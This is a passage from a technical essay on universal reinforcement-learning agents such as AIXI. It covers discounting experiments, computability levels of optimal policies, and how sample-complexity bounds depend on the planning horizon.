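Lamont and colleagues used this method in an experiment run in AIXIjs, a platform for simulating universal agents in a web browser. The agent chooses between an immediate reward of 4, which returns it to the starting state, and a reward of 1,000 for six moves in a row. The agent knows its environment, so learning cannot change its behaviour. Over 200 steps, an agent that always works towards the large reward collects 33,000, and one that always takes the small reward collects 792.

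| Discount | Search depth | C | Samples | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ from 0.1 to 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 | small reward up to γ = 0.4, erratic at 0.5, large reward from 0.6 |
| Hyperbolic, κ from 1 to 3 | 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 | large reward below κ = 1.8, small reward from 1.8 |
| Power, α = 1.01 | 7 | 0.001 | 100,000 | small reward for about 100 steps, a mixture until about step 150, then large reward |

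The full paper and the conference abstract give the two hyperbolic ranges in opposite order. The abstract's order must be right, because a larger κ makes an agent more impatient.

The power-discounted agent collected 15,412, which can only be 15 large rewards and 103 small ones. On their poster, Lamont and colleagues put the switch to the large reward at around step 100 and write that the growing horizon directly caused it. But an exact planner would work towards the large reward from the start. At step 1, that reward is worth about 16 times as much as seven small ones, and at step 100 about 35 times as much. The advantage grows with age, as the theory predicts, but the small reward is never better. Even with α = 3, which makes a young agent far more impatient, an exact planner would take the small reward once and set out for the large one at step 2.

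The geometric runs also suggest that the search favoured the small reward too much. At γ = 0.5 the agent switched back and forth, which Lamont and colleagues attribute to a small difference between the two plans. But even if the large reward arrives only on the seventh step, it is worth 1,000 × 0.5^6, or about 16, compared with 8 for an endless stream of small rewards.

The switch at step 100 may come from the bonus in the search formula. If V uses the raw weights k^(-1.01), as the paper's definition of value suggests, all values shrink with age but the bonus doesn't. Between step 1 and step 100, the value of the large reward falls by a factor of about 18 and that of seven small ones by a factor of about 40. A young agent's search therefore concentrates early on whichever action looks best, and only 3 of the 128 seven-step plans reach the large reward. An older agent's search spreads its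 samples more evenly, so it is more likely to find one of those plans. Lamont and colleagues say they chose a small C and many samples because of the shrinking weights. Dividing the weights by Γ_k at every step would test this explanation, since it keeps values on the same scale without changing which plan is optimal.

The search depth also limits the experiment because an agent that searches seven steps ahead ignores later rewards. Its horizon can't grow beyond seven steps, whatever its discount. Ageing only makes the weights within those seven steps more equal. At step 1, the seventh step counts 14 per cent as much as the present one, and at step 100 it counts 94 per cent as much. If the large reward had taken eight moves to reach, the agent would not have found it at any age.

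A smaller payoff would make a better test. Suppose the large reward is 30 and the agent has the quadratic discount. At age k, six small rewards are worth 24/(k(k+6)) and the large one is worth 30/((k+5)(k+6)), so the large reward is worth more once k exceeds 20. An exact planner would switch at around step 20, and the growing horizon would be the only cause. There are few enough plans that it could check them all and avoid sampling error.

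### Levels of incomputability

No computer can run AIXI exactly, but some incomputable things are further out of reach than others. *On the Computability of AIXI* ranks agents by the arithmetical hierarchy, a scale from mathematical logic. Four of its levels are relevant here:

1. **Computable:** a program finds the answer and halts.
2. **Limit computable:** a program revises its answer until it is right, but we can't generally tell when that is.
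3. **Third level:** a program can produce such a series of revisions only with the help of an oracle, an imaginary device that tells it which ordinary programs halt.
4. **Fourth level:** the program needs a stronger oracle, which also tells it which programs halt when they can use the first one.

Level 2 is the highest level that an ordinary computer can approximate. Leike and Hutter therefore argue that an ideal agent should be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

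AIXI's level in the arithmetical hierarchy depends on how we define its value. Its class includes environments that may end, because the program behind them may stop producing percepts. The recursive definition weights each reward by the probability that the agent receives it, while the older, iterative definition counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, and another gives a reward of 0.01 and lets the environment continue without further rewards. An agent using the recursive definition takes the first action, and one using the iterative definition takes the second. If the environment can't end, the two definitions agree.

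| Agent | Optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Known computable environment that never ends | level 2 | level 1 |
| AIXI, recursive value, finite lifetime | level 3 | level 2 |
| AIXI, recursive value, discounted | level 3 | level 2 |
| AIXI, iterative value, finite lifetime | level 3 | level 2 |
| AIXI, iterative value, discounted | level 4 | level 3 |

The levels in the table are upper bounds, so an agent may be easier to compute than its level indicates. For any single lifetime m, a program could simply contain a finite lookup table of the optimal actions. The finite-lifetime rows therefore refer to one program that must produce the right policy for every m.

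Under the recursive definition, an infinite horizon does not raise the upper bounds. A program can approximate the expected reward from the first m steps from below, and each further step adds a nonnegative amount, so its estimate of the total only rises as it runs longer and includes more steps. The program divides this estimate by its estimates of the tail weight Γ_k and the probability of the history so far. Those estimates also only rise, so the quotient converges to the true value, which is therefore limit computable.

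Under the iterative definition, rewards count only if the history lasts until step m. Some histories end earlier, so the estimate can fall again as m grows. Determining whether the value exceeds some number therefore requires checking all larger m, which adds one more level. This level is not just an artefact of the proof, since Leike and Hutter show that, for a suitable universal machine, no policy within a certain ε of the optimum is limit computable under the iterative definition.

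The two right-hand columns differ because of ties. A program that computes better and better estimates of two values can eventually determine which is larger, unless they are equal, which it can never confirm. An agent that accepts a loss of ε can choose either option when the values are close enough. The ε can also shrink to zero at any computable rate as the agent ages, so its value still converges to that of the optimal policy.

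The results for AIXI also cover Hutter's universal discount 2^(-K(k)), because they require only that a program can approximate the weights from below. Under the recursive definition, AIXI with this discount has the same upper bounds as AIXI with a geometric discount or a finite lifetime. These bounds don't measure running time, so the three agents can share them even though their search trees differ enormously in size.

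The length of the horizon matters when the environment is known. The proof shows how to compute a policy within ε of the optimum by cutting off the search at the ε/2-effective horizon. A program can find this point if it can compute the weights and their tail sums, as it can for the geometric and quadratic discounts. No program can find it under the universal discount.

### Data requirements grow with the horizon

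Even with unlimited computing power, an agent needs experience. One measure of how much it needs is sample complexity, the number of time steps at which the agent's value is more than ε below the optimal value. Bounds on it usually hold with probability at least 1-δ, for a small δ.

Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, studied this for Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and a geometric discount. For an algorithm that acts on the most optimistic model its data allow, they proved an upper bound of about

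SA/(ε²(1-γ)³) · log(1/δ)

up to further logarithmic factors. This assumes that each action can lead to at most two next states. Without that assumption, their bound has an additional factor of about S. They also proved that for every algorithm there is a process in which, with probability at least δ, it makes about this many errors.

The cube exaggerates the effect of the horizon, because these values are plain discounted sums, which can be as large as 1/(1-γ). A gap of ε between normalized values is a gap of ε/(1-γ) between such sums. Putting that into the bound cancels two of the three factors and leaves

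SA/(ε²(1-γ)) = (SA/ε²) · quasi-horizon

times the logarithm. The number of errors thus grows linearly with the horizon. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also takes this work to suggest about H/ε² steps for a horizon H, with the other quantities fixed. For ten states, two actions and ε = 0.1, SA/ε² is 2,000. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is 40,000 steps for γ = 0.95 and 2 million for γ = 0.999.

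The process used to prove the lower bound shows why the growth is linear. The agent waits in a first state for about one quasi-horizon, then chooses an action that leads either to a good state, with reward 1 at every step, or to a bad one, with reward 0. It stays there for about another quasi-horizon before returning to the start. One action leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + 16ε on the normalized scale, and all the others do so with probability 1/2. To identify the better action, the agent has to choose about A/ε² times, however long its horizon. But a longer horizon makes every wait longer, and an agent that will choose wrongly already has too low a value while it waits.

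These theorems cover only geometric discounts. For an ageing agent, we can get a rough guide by putting its current quasi-horizon into the bound and comparing the result with its age. If the bound is larger, the agent may have been more than ε below the optimum at every step so far.

| Discount | Quasi-horizon at age k | Bound at age 1,000 | Bound at age 100 million | Age overtakes the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
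| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 20 | 40,000 | 40,000 | at 40,000 |
| Sub-geometric, e^(-√k)/√k | ≈ 2√k | ≈ 130,000 | ≈ 40 million | at about 16 million |
| Quadratic | k+1 | ≈ 2 million | ≈ 200 billion | never |
| Near the edge, 1/(k ln²k) | ≈ k ln k | ≈ 14 million | ≈ 3.7 trillion | never |

Under the quadratic discount, the bound is always about 2,000 times the agent's age, so the agent's age never reaches it. The agent's age also never reaches the bound under the other power discounts unless α is above about 2,001, and a smaller ε raises that threshold.

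This doesn't contradict the theorem that a Bayesian agent with a growing horizon learns to act optimally in every ergodic process. In any one process the average wait is fixed, so the agent makes more and more choices as it ages and eventually finds the best action. But for every age there is another process whose waits are about that long, so an agent of that age has had only one or two chances to choose. The impossibility theorem for quadratic discounting uses a similar construction, with a reward that the agent can find only through a test as long as its age.

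### Learning in episodes without paying for the horizon

Other researchers have found bounds that do not depend on the horizon at all. They study tasks made up of many episodes of H steps, with the agent starting again after each one. The transition probabilities are unknown but the same at every step.

Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound of about SAH²/ε² episodes for rewards of up to 1 per step. An episode's total reward can then be as large as H. Dividing that total by H cancels the H² and leaves a bound of about SA/ε² episodes. Each episode lasts H steps, so this is about SAH/ε² steps, as in the discounted case.

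Dividing by H assumes that no single reward exceeds 1/H, which excludes tasks like chess, where the only reward comes at the end. Jiang and Agarwal suggested in 2018 that theorists limit only the total reward of an episode to 1. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) adopts this condition to compare long tasks fairly with short ones. According to *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), converting older bounds to this setting brings back powers of H.

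Later algorithms reduced the dependence on the horizon H and then removed it. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020) presents the first computationally efficient algorithm whose sample complexity grows only with the logarithm of H. The 2021 paper's bound doesn't depend on H, but it grows exponentially with the number of states. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) also avoids any dependence on H, and its regret over K episodes is about √(S⁹A³K), which is polynomial in the number of states.

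The latest bound comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*. Up to logarithms of S, A, K and 1/δ, their algorithm's regret is at most

√(SAK) + S⁸A³

No algorithm can improve on the first term by more than logarithmic factors, even in a bandit where each episode is a single choice made after seeing one of S situations. For ten states and two actions, this term falls to 0.1 per episode after 2,000 episodes, whether an episode has ten steps or ten billion. The second term is 800 million, so the full bound reaches 0.1 per episode only after about eight billion episodes. It is an open question whether an algorithm can avoid this long initial phase.

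Their proof uses the fact that a state's value, the best reward achievable from it, never falls as the number of remaining steps grows. An algorithm has to make its estimated transition probabilities accurate enough for every possible number of remaining steps, and each number has its own list of state values. If these H lists were unrelated, this would add a factor of log H. But because the values never fall and lie between 0 and 1, rounding them to a grid with spacing ε leaves at most 1 + S/ε different lists, however large H is. The full proof needs more careful rounding, because this simple kind can make the estimates look noisier than they are.

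These results concern processes small enough to list every state. For larger ones, theorists often assume that transition probabilities are linear in known features of states and actions. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) lists as an open problem whether a computationally efficient algorithm can achieve regret that grows no faster than a power of log H in such processes.

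A universal agent can't count on any of these savings, because it lives only once and nobody resets its environment. Suppose an agent with the quadratic discount divides its life into stretches that each double its age. By age one million it has completed about 20 of them, and to complete 2,000 it would have to reach an age with 603 digits. The environment's rules may also change from one step to the next. Zhou and colleagues note that when the transition probabilities vary within an episode, the number of unknowns grows with H, and a factor of about √H in the regret is in general unavoidable.
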